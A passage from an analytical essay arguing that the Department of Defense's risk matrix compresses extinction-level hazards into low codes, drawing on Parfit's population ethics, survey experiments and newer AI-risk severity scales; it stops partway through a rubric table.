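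Rejecting the average does not obviously help defend the matrix. Someone who considers one enormous disaster worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents would put extinction even further above a single death. Extinction would rank lower for someone who thinks people should ignore very small probabilities, but the department doesn't ignore them, since an official must still accept a hazard coded 1E.

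Every cell in the Catastrophic column has the same weakness. If a mishap can kill anywhere from one person to 8 billion, the cells cover the following ranges.

| Code | Risk level | Fewest expected deaths | Most expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | High | 0.1 | 8 billion |
| 1B | High | 0.01 | Just under 800 million |
| 1C | High | 0.001 | Just under 80 million |
| 1D | Serious | 0.000001 | Just under 8 million |
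| 1E | Medium | No minimum | Just under 8,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that a reader can't tell from the codes alone which of two Catastrophic hazards is larger. An upper limit on severity would shrink the overlap. For example, if no mishap could kill more than ten people, 1E would stop at 0.00001 expected deaths, a hundredth of the smallest value in 1C.

### About ten steps above the threshold

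Hegna (2019), in *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, offers a way to measure the gap on the department's own scale. Hegna, a retired safety engineer, models accidents as random events that arrive at a rate λ and cause an average loss μ. The risk h is their product:

h = λ × μ

Hegna reads a probability level as a band of rates and a severity category as a band of average losses, arranged logarithmically. Each step up in severity is a tenfold increase in loss, which cancels a tenfold fall in probability. This reading fits the dollar boundaries well but the probability levels less well, because they are not equally wide. Hegna's memoir, which he calls "experienced but non-scholarly advocacy", was not peer-reviewed.

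Hegna argues that two accident processes in the same cell differ but are indistinguishable in practice, because the bands match the limits of human intuition. That is plausible for an ordinary cell. A Critical and Occasional hazard (2C) has an expected loss between $1,000 and $100,000, a hundredfold range, and few engineers could estimate the expected loss from a rare accident much more precisely than that. But people can easily distinguish one death from the end of humanity, so the argument does not justify putting both in 1E.

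The table's Catastrophic category begins at either one death or a $10 million loss, which implies a value of $10 million per life. At that rate, 8 billion deaths amount to $80 quadrillion, or 8 billion times the threshold. Extinction therefore lies about 9.9 tenfold steps above the point where the category begins. The exact value of a life hardly matters, since $5 million gives 9.6 steps and $20 million gives 10.2. The values that US agencies use in judging safety rules, around $10 million or somewhat more, lie within that range.

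The department's three dollar boundaries span only two tenfold steps, from $100,000 to $10 million. If each category above them covered one step, Catastrophic would end at $100 million and the scale would need nine more categories to reach extinction. A crash that kills 300 people would be about two and a half steps above the threshold of one death, and a disaster that kills a million would be six steps above it. These figures count only people now alive, not anyone who would have been born later.

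Open-ended top categories already cause trouble in ordinary industry. JPT describes a matrix whose highest category begins at $20 million. A company using it would give the same severity rating to a $20 million loss and a $50 billion one, the scale of BP's losses after the Macondo oil-well blowout. The larger loss is 2,500 times the smaller, a difference of about three and a half tenfold steps. Including extinction in the Catastrophic category makes that category span nearly three times as many steps.

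### The missing floor under Improbable

The lowest probability category has no lower limit, so an extinction hazard at 1 in 10 million gets the same code as one at 1 in 1,000 trillion, although expected deaths are 800 in the first case and 0.000008 in the second. Cell 1E therefore covers hazards of unlimited severity and of any probability below its threshold.

Adding one more probability level below Improbable would not be enough to repair the ranking. The smallest hazard coded 1C is a single death at a probability of one in a thousand. Extinction would have fewer expected deaths than that only if its probability were below about 1 in 8 trillion, which is 8 million times lower than the upper limit of Improbable.

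Engineers can rarely support estimates anywhere near that low. Gregorian and Yoo recall that Boeing predicted 10 million flight hours between failures of the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner. Two battery fires occurred within 52,000 flight hours. Counted per flight hour, the predicted rate is Improbable, but the observed rate, about 1 in 26,000, is Remote. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the estimate, at least on this short record. The same error in the extinction example would raise expected deaths from 800 to about 300,000 and change the code from 1E to 1D.

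Gregorian and Yoo interviewed 23 people who work on risk across the department, including safety engineers, program managers and contractors, and their findings suggest that such probability estimates are often weak to begin with. They concluded that probability could be entirely subjective, depending on the program. A program that uses experimental components may have no failure data, so its manager would have to make up the numbers. They propose rating how well the available safeguards control a hazard instead of how likely it is, which would avoid the problem that the Improbable category has no lower limit. But their risk rating still includes severity, and they designed their matrix to comply with MIL-STD-882E, so the Catastrophic category would presumably still have no upper limit.

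### One hazard with two possible codes

A hazard may lead to several outcomes, and Cox points out that nobody can choose a severity category objectively when the consequences are uncertain. For existential hazards, the choice of category can reverse the result.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory has a 0.5% chance of a leak that kills one worker. In one of every 50,000 such leaks, the pathogen also escapes unnoticed and eventually kills everyone, so the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 million. Rating the hazard by its usual outcome gives 1C, or High, but rating it by its worst outcome gives 1E, or Medium, so considering the worst case lowers the risk level. The department's current definition of severity does not specify which outcome to use.

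Suppose the laboratory stocks a drug for exposed staff, after which only one infected worker in 10,000 dies. The chance of a single death falls to 1 in 2 million, and both outcomes are now coded 1E. The program can report that it has reduced the risk from High to Medium, but expected deaths have fallen only from 800.005 to about 800, because the drug does nothing about an unnoticed escape.

An engineer could avoid the confusion by giving each outcome its own entry. The standard permits this, since it refers to the "potential mishap(s)" for each hazard. The log would then rate the worker's death High and extinction Medium.

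### Whether strict treatment would make compression harmless

Range compression matters only if it changes what people do. If every Catastrophic hazard went to the most senior official and received the strongest safeguards, knowing which hazards were more severe would not change the decision.

The department's approach to software comes close to this, because engineers leave out likelihood when they first decide how much analysis and testing a function needs. An autonomous function that could end humanity and one that could kill a single person would therefore both get the most demanding analysis and testing, however small the estimated chance of failure.

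The defence fails at the next stage, when an official accepts the risk, because less senior officials can accept less probable risks. A program manager can accept the rare extinction hazard, which has 160,000 times the expected deaths of the more likely single-death hazard, but the single-death hazard must go to the head of acquisition for a military department or above.

The department could change this by sending every Catastrophic hazard to the same senior official. Signing off on one hazard takes little effort, but a program may have many hazards that could each kill someone and are each very unlikely to do so. The extinction hazard would reach the official under the same code as all of them.

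Requiring the same safeguards for every hazard in the category would be harder still. At $10 million per life, expected deaths alone would justify spending $1 to remove the rare single death, $50,000 to remove the likelier one, and $8 billion to remove the rare extinction hazard. A requirement strict enough for extinction would be ruinously expensive if programs applied it to every hazard that could kill one person, and one they could afford for all those hazards would be much too weak for extinction. Cox argues more generally that organisations cannot allocate safety money effectively using matrix categories. Here, justified budgets within one category differ by a factor of 8 billion.

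### The matrix as a way of sorting hazards

Many practitioners would say that matrices weren't designed for these calculations, or for comparing a mechanic's death with the end of humanity. An engineer uses a matrix to sort the hazards of a single program so that people deal with the worst ones first. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* is consistent with this purpose, since it describes the rating in each cell as the "relative significance" of the issues there.

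Talbot (2018) defends matrices but also lists their limitations. He says they give some consistency, focus decision-makers on the highest priorities and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He later argues that an organisation should set severity levels to fit its own size, because a $1 million loss would be catastrophic for a $200,000 project but insignificant for an organisation with $2 billion in assets. He also complains that critics often choose badly designed matrices and vaguely worded risks, which would undermine any method.

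His complaint has some force against the oil and gas examples, because JPT reports that most of the papers Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined assigned colours inconsistently. The complaint has less force here, because the department's matrix passes Cox's test of weak consistency. The reversal between the extinction hazard and the single death comes from the missing upper limit and would occur no matter how clearly an engineer worded the risk.

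The better argument for the sorting defence compares expected deaths. A hazard coded 1E has a probability below one in a million, so it must threaten more than a thousand deaths before its expected deaths can exceed those of the smallest 1C hazard. As long as no mishap on a program's list could kill more than a thousand people, every 1C hazard has more expected deaths than every 1E hazard, as the levels High and Medium imply. Few accidents with a single aircraft, vehicle or ship would kill that many, so for most of what the department buys, the open top category does little to disturb that part of the order. Smaller reversals between neighbouring levels remain possible, but a program can tolerate them.

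There is little evidence that matrices help even with ordinary hazards. Cox found little research that rigorously tested whether they improve decisions, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that they do. Gregorian and Yoo's interviews give Talbot mixed support. Some managers valued the matrix because everyone understands it and it helps senior people focus quickly on the higher risks. Others described risk reviews that staff prepared to "make the boss happy", and details of the analysis tended to disappear as results moved up to program managers. Gregorian and Yoo warn in their thesis that low-frequency catastrophic events may not get the priority they need, because too few data exist to suggest that they could happen.

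The sorting defence also fails when a single program has both kinds of hazard. The same list could include an accidental nuclear missile launch and a technician's fall from a maintenance platform. If engineers estimated the probability of the launch at 1 in 10 million and of the fall at 1 in 200, the matrix would rank the fall first, even though sorting hazards within one program is the use the defence is meant to protect.

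The department also uses its ratings across programs. A hazard's risk level determines which official must accept it anywhere in the department, so the levels work as a common scale whether or not anyone intended one. The scale works poorly when many systems each carry a small chance of the same disaster. Hegna complains that the risks of separate hazards should add up but do not under the standard. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction, their combined chance would be about 1 in 10,000, with 800,000 expected deaths. That would be Serious if anyone rated it as one hazard. Under the current rules, each system's program manager could accept a Medium risk without hearing about the others.

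Critics of risk matrices disagree about whether to replace them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and argues for quantitative methods instead. Cox asked only that people use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. A bare number for an extinction hazard would also be easy to misread, since the estimated probability might be wrong by a factor of hundreds. Still, an official would learn more from "8 billion deaths, about 1 in 10 million, very uncertain" than from "1E".

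The department already requires each program to keep a hazard tracking system that records the possible mishap next to its rating, so the words "death of all humans" could appear in the same row as the code. But an official who sorted the list by risk level would see every High and Serious hazard before reaching that row.

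## Whether extinction differs in kind from a disaster people recover from

The death toll may be the wrong measure of how bad extinction is. By that measure, the end of humanity is barely worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone, and many philosophers who write about extinction think this badly understates the loss. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) treats it as a key concept of the field that extinction differs from other catastrophes in kind, not just in degree. If so, adding categories for larger death tolls to a severity scale would still miss much of what makes extinction bad.

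### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known case for a difference in kind comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would pick the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between that war and extinction was "very much greater".

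Counting only deaths would favour the majority view. In a world of 8 billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and killing the survivors adds 80 million, so the first loss is 99 times the second. On a scale that starts at 0 for one death and rises by 1 for each tenfold increase, the 99% war is at 9.899 and extinction at 9.903, a difference too small to justify putting them in separate categories.

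Parfit looks instead at how much time humanity may have left. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. He writes that if this possible history were a single day, civilization so far would have lasted a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds for 5,000 years in a billion). The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could still have the rest of that history.

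Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people would have had. Others think a mere sum of happiness has little value, and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would also find extinction extremely bad, because they expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries.

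### The premises and the numbers

The utilitarian argument has three premises:

- People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now.
- If humanity survives, there could be a vast number of them, and their lives would be good on the whole.
- Survivors of a 99% war could rebuild, so only the last 1% of deaths would close off that future.

Beckstead, Singer and Wage also argue that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, not the billions of painful deaths. Their example is the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which on one theory nearly wiped out our ancestors. Had it killed them all, the death toll would have been small by modern standards, but none of the people born since would have existed.

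*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Bostrom's estimate that at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length are possible, which is 1.25 million times the present population and which he considers conservative. Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, cites an estimate of similar size, which would make a war that killed everyone roughly a million times worse than one that killed 99%. If Bostrom's future lives count equally with present ones, extinction is 16 tenfold steps above a single death instead of 9.9, while a war that kills 99% of people and is followed by full recovery stays near 9.9.

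Estimates in money can hide the difference between extinction and a disaster people recover from. Rendall reports that Richard Posner put the cost of extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion in 2004. That is only 7.8 tenfold steps above the $10 million at which the Catastrophic category begins, and less than 8 billion deaths would cost at $10 million each.

### People who would never be born

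On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but those who would have been born later never exist, so they lose nothing. On this view, a war that kills 99% of people is nearly as bad as extinction.

Parfit replies with an example in which a cheap energy policy, chosen over an expensive one, leaves people a few generations later with much poorer lives and kills many of them. A large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so these people would never have existed under the expensive policy and had no better alternative. In a recorded talk, Parfit says that narrow person-affecting principles therefore imply that the cheap policy could not be wrong, which he thinks is clearly false. On his No-Difference View, the effects are just as bad as they would be if they were worse for particular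 people.

The reply weakens the strictest person-affecting views but does not extend to extinction, because the victims of the cheap policy exist and suffer, while extinction leaves nobody to suffer. One can accept the No-Difference View and still deny that failing to create happy people is bad. Parfit admitted in 1984 that he had not found a general theory that solved such problems.

Safety engineers already accept that harm to future people counts. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a lazy technician who does not check a tank of buried nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born either way. The Department of Defense's standard covers disposal and does not restrict Catastrophic mishaps to those that kill people now alive, so an engineer would presumably rate this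 one Catastrophic. But the standard has no way to count people who will never live, because it counts only people who will live and be harmed.

Many people hold a middle position, the procreation asymmetry, on which adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Critics have claimed that this would make extinction desirable, since any future generation would include some miserable people and the happy ones would not offset them. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) uses small numerical examples of lifetime welfare to show that the asymmetry doesn't imply this.

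| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

Outcome C only adds a good life to A, so according to the asymmetry C is not better than A. C is better than B, because the same two people exist, they are equally well off, and their total welfare is higher. B therefore cannot be better than A, or C would be too. But B differs from A only in a gain for Afryea, which is good, and an extra life worth living. That extra life was supposed to be neutral, yet it has cancelled the gain.

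Mogensen shows that a neutral addition can also cancel a loss, so a future with some miserable lives need not be worse than no future. But it can cancel a gain too, so someone who accepts the asymmetry may be unable to conclude that survival is better than extinction, even if they value the art and science that future people would produce. The deaths would then be the clearest loss they could still identify.

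### Discounting and the length of the future

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. Suppose for simplicity that 100 million people are born every year for as long as humanity lasts. If a life counts for 3% less with each year's delay, all future births together count as much as 3.3 billion present lives, so the first 99% of deaths would be a larger loss than the extinction of the survivors. At a 1% discount rate, future births count as much as 10 billion present lives, but the first 99% of deaths would probably still be the larger loss, because they would also prevent births while the survivors rebuilt the population.

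Discounting lives themselves is hard to defend. At 3% a year, 1,000 people killed by the neglected waste tank 200 years from now would count for fewer than three people killed today, and few safety engineers would accept that as a reason not to check the tank.

A better reason to discount is that future people may never exist. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people who face both their own death and the extinction of humanity. In every scenario it considers, extinction risk makes people more impatient, whereas having children can at least partly offset the effect of individual mortality. Acknowledging the risk therefore "reduces the incentive to prevent it", in the words of the subtitle. This finding is about how people behave, not how bad extinction would be. The risk itself does matter for Parfit's argument, though, because the expected number of future lives depends on how long humanity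 is likely to last.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) suggests that humanity may not last long. It defends the doomsday argument, which assumes that we are typical of all the people who will ever live and infers that we are unlikely to be among the very first. It concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2%. The argument is controversial, but if the risk were exactly 0.2% every year and the catastrophe were extinction, humanity could expect another 500 years, or 50 billion births.

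Parfit ranks the loss from killing the last 1% of people above the loss from killing the first 99%. This ranking requires a very long future, not just one that holds more people than are alive now. If the survivors of a 99% war needed centuries to rebuild and half of 50 billion future births never happened, the loss from the first 99% would be 32.9 billion lives (7.9 billion deaths and 25 billion missing births). The loss from the last 1% would be 25.1 billion.

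Ord gives a reason to expect the risk to change. Mogensen quotes him as saying that the present level is unsustainable, so this period is unlikely to last more than a few centuries, "one way or another". If people survive it and become safer, the future could still be immense. A 1% chance of 10¹⁶ lives is worth 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, far more than the present population. This argument will not persuade anyone who refuses to let small chances of huge outcomes decide a question.

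### Whether the future would be good

*'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on what the word means, says that many philosophers take it for granted that extinction would be bad. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog questions this by considering whether one should deflect an asteroid. The author does not find it obvious that one should. The post cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, which they call conservative, of one quadrillion (10¹⁵) future people. If that many people are still to come, so is an enormous amount of suffering, both for them and for the animals that far outnumber them.

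Mogensen notes that Parfit, in his last book, only leaned towards thinking that the future would be worth it, and wrote that our descendants "might" make it very good. The philosopher David Benatar is confident that it would be better if there were no more people or conscious life at all.

Despite these doubts, extinction still differs greatly in value from the 99% war, unless the good and bad in the future would roughly cancel out or neither should count. If the future would be very bad, the last 1% of deaths would still make a far greater difference than the first 99%, but the difference would be an improvement because those deaths would prevent that future.

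Some theories do not simply add up the value of separate lives. On an average view, for instance, extra people make an outcome better only if they raise average welfare. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) examines what such theories imply when our choices cannot affect most of the people who ever live. It measures the importance of avoiding an existential catastrophe by the greatest loss of welfare that the present generation should accept to prevent it. Because this measure is an amount, anyone who uses it treats extinction as different in degree from other disasters, though the difference may be very large.

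### Whether survivors would recover

A war that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, perhaps scattered over ruined and irradiated countries. Parfit doesn't argue that they would recover, and Schubert and colleagues used a death toll of 80% in their experiments to make recovery more plausible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that a collapse with no later recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. If the Toba eruption really did bring humans close to extinction, their recovery from it is also somewhat encouraging.

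It is easy to work out how much this matters. Let r be the chance that the survivors recover and F the number of future lives if humanity keeps its prospects, and ignore any delay. The losses, in billions of lives, are then:

first 99% = 7.92 + (1 − r)F

last 1% = 0.08 + rF

Here r is the chance that the survivors recover after a disaster kills 99% of people, and F is the number of future lives if they do. Killing the last 1% is a greater loss than killing the first 99% only if (2r − 1)F is more than 7.84 billion, which requires r to be above one half. If F is 10¹⁵ and r is 90%, losing the last 1% is about nine times as bad as losing the first 99%. If r is 40%, losing the first 99% is at least 1.5 times as bad as losing the last 1%, however large F is.

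Doubt about recovery undermines Parfit's ranking, but it doesn't make the number of deaths the right measure of severity. If the survivors would probably never recover, the 99% war is an existential catastrophe, and most of the expected loss comes in the step from peace to that war. A category based on his argument should include any event after which recovery is impossible, even if some people survive.

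### The argument from correction

Grey and Segerie point out that people can't learn from failure after an existential catastrophe, so they have to prevent one. By contrast, people were able to act on what they learned from the two battery failures on the Boeing 787 in January 2013, which killed nobody. Regulators grounded the fleet, Boeing redesigned the battery system, and airlines were flying the aircraft again within months.

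A good safety record can depend heavily on correcting flaws after the first accidents. Suppose a type of aircraft has a hidden flaw that would cause one crash a year, with 200 deaths each time, over 30 years of service. Left alone, the flaw would kill 6,000 people. If investigators find it after two crashes and it is corrected, it kills 400, so correction prevents 93% of the deaths. Risk matrices don't show it, but engineers who underestimate an ordinary risk can usually count on a similar chance to correct the mistake, which they wouldn't have if they underestimated a risk of extinction.

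Every death is irreversible, but when a mechanic dies, his colleagues can find out why and protect the next mechanic. *The Paradox of Doom* makes the broader point that our species survives because people do not all die at the same time.

People can also learn from near misses and small failures. After the Cuban Missile Crisis ended without nuclear war, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963. In the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, people could still correct each smaller disruption before the final shock, which is one reason she wants AI governance to deal with them. But people can't learn from these events how often the last safeguard would fail.

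After an extinction there are no more accidents to prevent, so losing the chance to learn from it harms only people who would have lived later. Someone who gives those people no weight cannot call extinction worse on this ground. They can still accept the argument as a reason for caution, because people alive now need to get the safeguards right at the first attempt.

Permanent disempowerment differs from extinction because people survive but can't undo the mistake. If the systems that run their economy harm them, they can't change those systems. The people harmed are the survivors themselves, so the argument doesn't depend on any claim about people not yet born. It also covers a case that Parfit's comparison leaves out, because disempowerment need not kill anyone.

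The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E already applies the same principle to the environment, where reversibility alone can decide whether a significant impact is Critical or Catastrophic. No other severity criterion in the standard uses the word "irreversible."

### What people judge when asked

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. In a preliminary American sample of 183, 78% called human extinction bad, and most felt strongly that it needed to be prevented. The main experiments examined whether people find it uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who put them in the expected order then said which difference was greater. Choosing the difference between 80% and 100% counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

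The researchers randomly assigned members of the British and American public to one of five versions. The control version gave only the bare outcomes. One version replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. The salience version added a reminder that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future, but not from the 100% one. In the utopia version, humanity went on to a very long and happy future unless everyone died. The students and a group of people devoted to reducing existential risk saw only the control and utopia versions. The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

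| Version | British public (1,251) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's guess was right. The researchers think people focus on the victims, because more participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when sterility caused the extinction and nobody died. The sterility result is weaker, since in the American sample the difference from the control version narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

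The salience and utopia results are harder to interpret. The reminder comes close to stating Parfit's argument, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even so, half the British sample and about 60% of the American sample found the first difference greater. The utopia version guarantees recovery and a good future, which removes two of the doubts discussed above, and most participants then agreed with Parfit. Disagreement with him in the other versions may therefore come partly from people's expectations about the future and not only from their values.

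The group devoted to reducing existential risk is small and self-selected. The researchers recruited it through a newsletter and social media groups, and kept only people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The study shows that people who act on this concern answer the question differently from people who don't, but not which group is right.

The American and student samples were replications within the original study. A later paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), did not repeat the comparison between near-extinction and extinction, but found that 66% and 69% of two American samples and 70% of a Chinese sample thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. That is lower than the earlier 78%, probably in part because participants could now also answer "neither good nor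 bad". Among the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. People seem to recognise Parfit's reasons when shown them, even if they give more weight to deaths when comparing catastrophes.

One of these experiments comes close to testing what a longer severity scale would do. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among participants who had first considered the death of everyone in a city of one million, it was 9.5%. Considering a smaller disaster first apparently made extinction look more serious. But doing so did not change how participants divided resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare and education, so new severity categories might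 change ratings without changing budgets.

### What each view needs from a severity scale

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides positions on human extinction into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the way it happens, such as through mass death. On further-loss views, the end of the species is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humanity, though they can still think killing everyone would be terrible. These positions lead to different severity scales, as do different further-loss views.

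| View | What it counts | What the scale needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence and strict person-affecting views | Deaths and suffering | Categories based on deaths, with no line between 99% and 100% |
| Pro-extinctionist views | The harm done to people on the way to extinction | The same |
| Classical utilitarianism | Deaths and lost future lives | A longer scale, up to about 16 tenfold steps |
| Value in the arts, sciences and justice, or in humanity itself | Achievements or a species that nobody can replace | A separate category |
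| Argument from correction | The loss of any chance to recover | A separate category, which includes permanent disempowerment |

Classical utilitarians are Parfit's best-known allies, but on their view extinction does not strictly differ in kind. They count a lost future life as the same sort of loss as a death, and extinction involves far more of these losses. Still, no death toll could fall in the six steps between 9.9 and 16, because no one would be left to kill. In practice, a utilitarian engineer and someone who believes in a difference in kind would want much the same top category, one for outcomes that end humanity's future. Bostrom goes further and argues that reducing existential risk should come before other goals.

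People who value humanity for its own sake have a more direct reason to put extinction in a separate category, because no number of deaths measures the loss of the species. Mogensen thinks valuing humanity in this way gives less reason to ensure its survival than defenders claim. People whose argument relies on our ability to correct mistakes need a category defined by whether recovery is possible. That category would include a healthy but disempowered population, which a death count would miss.

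Someone who counts only deaths would gain nothing from a category for irrecoverable outcomes, but would still want the department to divide the Catastrophic category by death toll.

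## Severity scales that add levels above a single death

Several severity scales, most of them for risks from AI, have multiple levels above a single death. They differ in where the top level starts and which outcomes it includes.

### Bostrom's grid

The oldest of these scales, Bostrom's grid, uses no numbers. Its 2013 version sorts harms by scope and severity. Scope has five levels: personal (one person), local (a region or a distinct group), global (all or much of the human population), trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity has three: imperceptible, endurable and crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A fatal car crash is personal and crushing, a genocide is local and crushing, and an existential risk is pan-generational and crushing.

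Scope extends through time, so the grid separates outcomes with similar death counts. Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is global, or perhaps trans-generational, if the survivors recover, while extinction is pan-generational. The grid is coarse elsewhere. A pandemic that kills 100 million people and one that kills 7 billion are both global and crushing, provided that the survivors rebuild in time.

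Comfortable disempowerment is hard to rate because people's quality of life need not fall, so an assessor could call it merely endurable. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk would still include it, because humanity would have lost most of its potential. His figure also shows, in brackets, a scope wider than pan-generational ("cosmic") and a severity worse than crushing ("hellish"), so the scale can extend further in both scope and severity.

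### Six levels inside the Catastrophic category

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries to general-purpose AI systems. An assessor traces how something the system can do, knows or has access to could lead step by step to harm, then assigns the outcome one of six Harm Severity Levels. As a check, the fourth column below converts each death threshold to dollars at $10 million per life.

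| Level | Deaths, from | Damage, from | Deaths at $10 million each | Examples given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $7 billion | 9/11, Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $400 billion | The Iraq War |
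| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $5,000 trillion | A third world war |

Level 1 starts at one death or $10 million, the same threshold as the Department of Defense's Catastrophic category, so all six levels fit inside that category. A program that wanted a longer scale could in principle keep the department's three lower categories and replace Catastrophic with these six levels.

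The death thresholds come from the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on). If F(k) is the k-th of them, then

upper end of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7), rounded

F(8) is 21, so level 1 ends at about 20 deaths. Multiplying by 34 gives 714, the end of level 2. Multiplying in turn by 55, 89 and 144 gives 39,270, 3,495,030 and 503,284,320, the ends of levels 3, 4 and 5. Each rounded result is where the next level starts. The formula would end level 6 at about 117 billion deaths, some 15 times the number of people alive, so only the size of the population limits that level.

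The levels widen with severity, from a factor of 20 at level 1 to about 140 at level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues justify this by the way harm from AI can cascade through society, and they chose the starting number to give thresholds of practical sizes. Nobody has shown that disasters follow the Fibonacci sequence used to set the boundaries, so the exact boundaries are a design choice, and a different sequence would have worked as well.

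The damage column departs from $10 million per death at two levels. At level 4 the printed figure is $40 billion instead of the expected $400 billion, most likely because of a misplaced zero. Hurricane Katrina, the scale's example for level 3, caused about $125 billion of damage at the time, which exceeds the printed level 4 figure but not the expected one. At level 6 the figure is about a twelfth of the expected $5,000 trillion, perhaps because the world does not contain that much wealth. The column for lost jobs has a similar error, with its threshold falling from 12 million people at level 4 to 15,000 at level 5.

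Level 6 is also the first level in any of these tables that clearly covers a prosperous but disempowered humanity. One of its economic criteria is near-total capture of economic value by AI, which could happen without any deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues' worked examples for the level include an AI system that robustly disempowers humanity.

The framework combines severity with a likelihood level to give a risk level from 0 to 9. It improves the order of four invented hazards that the department's matrix ranked badly, although the middle two tie.

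| Hazard | Expected deaths | Department's rating | Severity and likelihood levels | Risk level, 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death, 1 in 10 million | 0.0000001 | Medium | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| One death, 1 in 200 | 0.005 | High | 1 and 6 | 3 |
| 100 deaths, 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | Serious | 2 and 5 | 3 |
| Extinction, 1 in 10 million | 800 | Medium | 6 and 2 | 6 |

Extinction now ranks first, and the tie matters little because the expected deaths of the tied hazards differ only twofold. The scale still has problems at both ends. Risk level 9 includes both certain extinction, with 8 billion expected deaths, and a one-in-ten chance of 3.5 million deaths, with 350,000 expected deaths. The lowest ordinary likelihood level stops at 1 in 100 million and the level below it starts at 1 in a trillion, so a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction, with 0.8 expected deaths, falls between them. Its risk level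 is 6 if the likelihood is rounded up and 0 if it is rounded down.

Level 6 also gives a war that killed 500 million people and left the rest to rebuild the same severity as extinction. Extinction would kill only 16 times as many people, about 8 billion, but it would also leave no one to rebuild, which is the difference Parfit emphasized. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the workbook that implements the framework as an alpha version in initial user testing, so nobody yet knows whether separate teams would give the same hazard the same level.

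### The Delphi study's five levels

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a shorter scale with a much larger group of people. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see one another's answers and reasons and may change their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five severity levels according to how likely each level of harm was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that organizations and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

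The rubric covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment, privacy and civil rights. Experts who expected several kinds were to use whichever gave the highest level. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has put a version of the rubric online. Three of its ten columns read roughly as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
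|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
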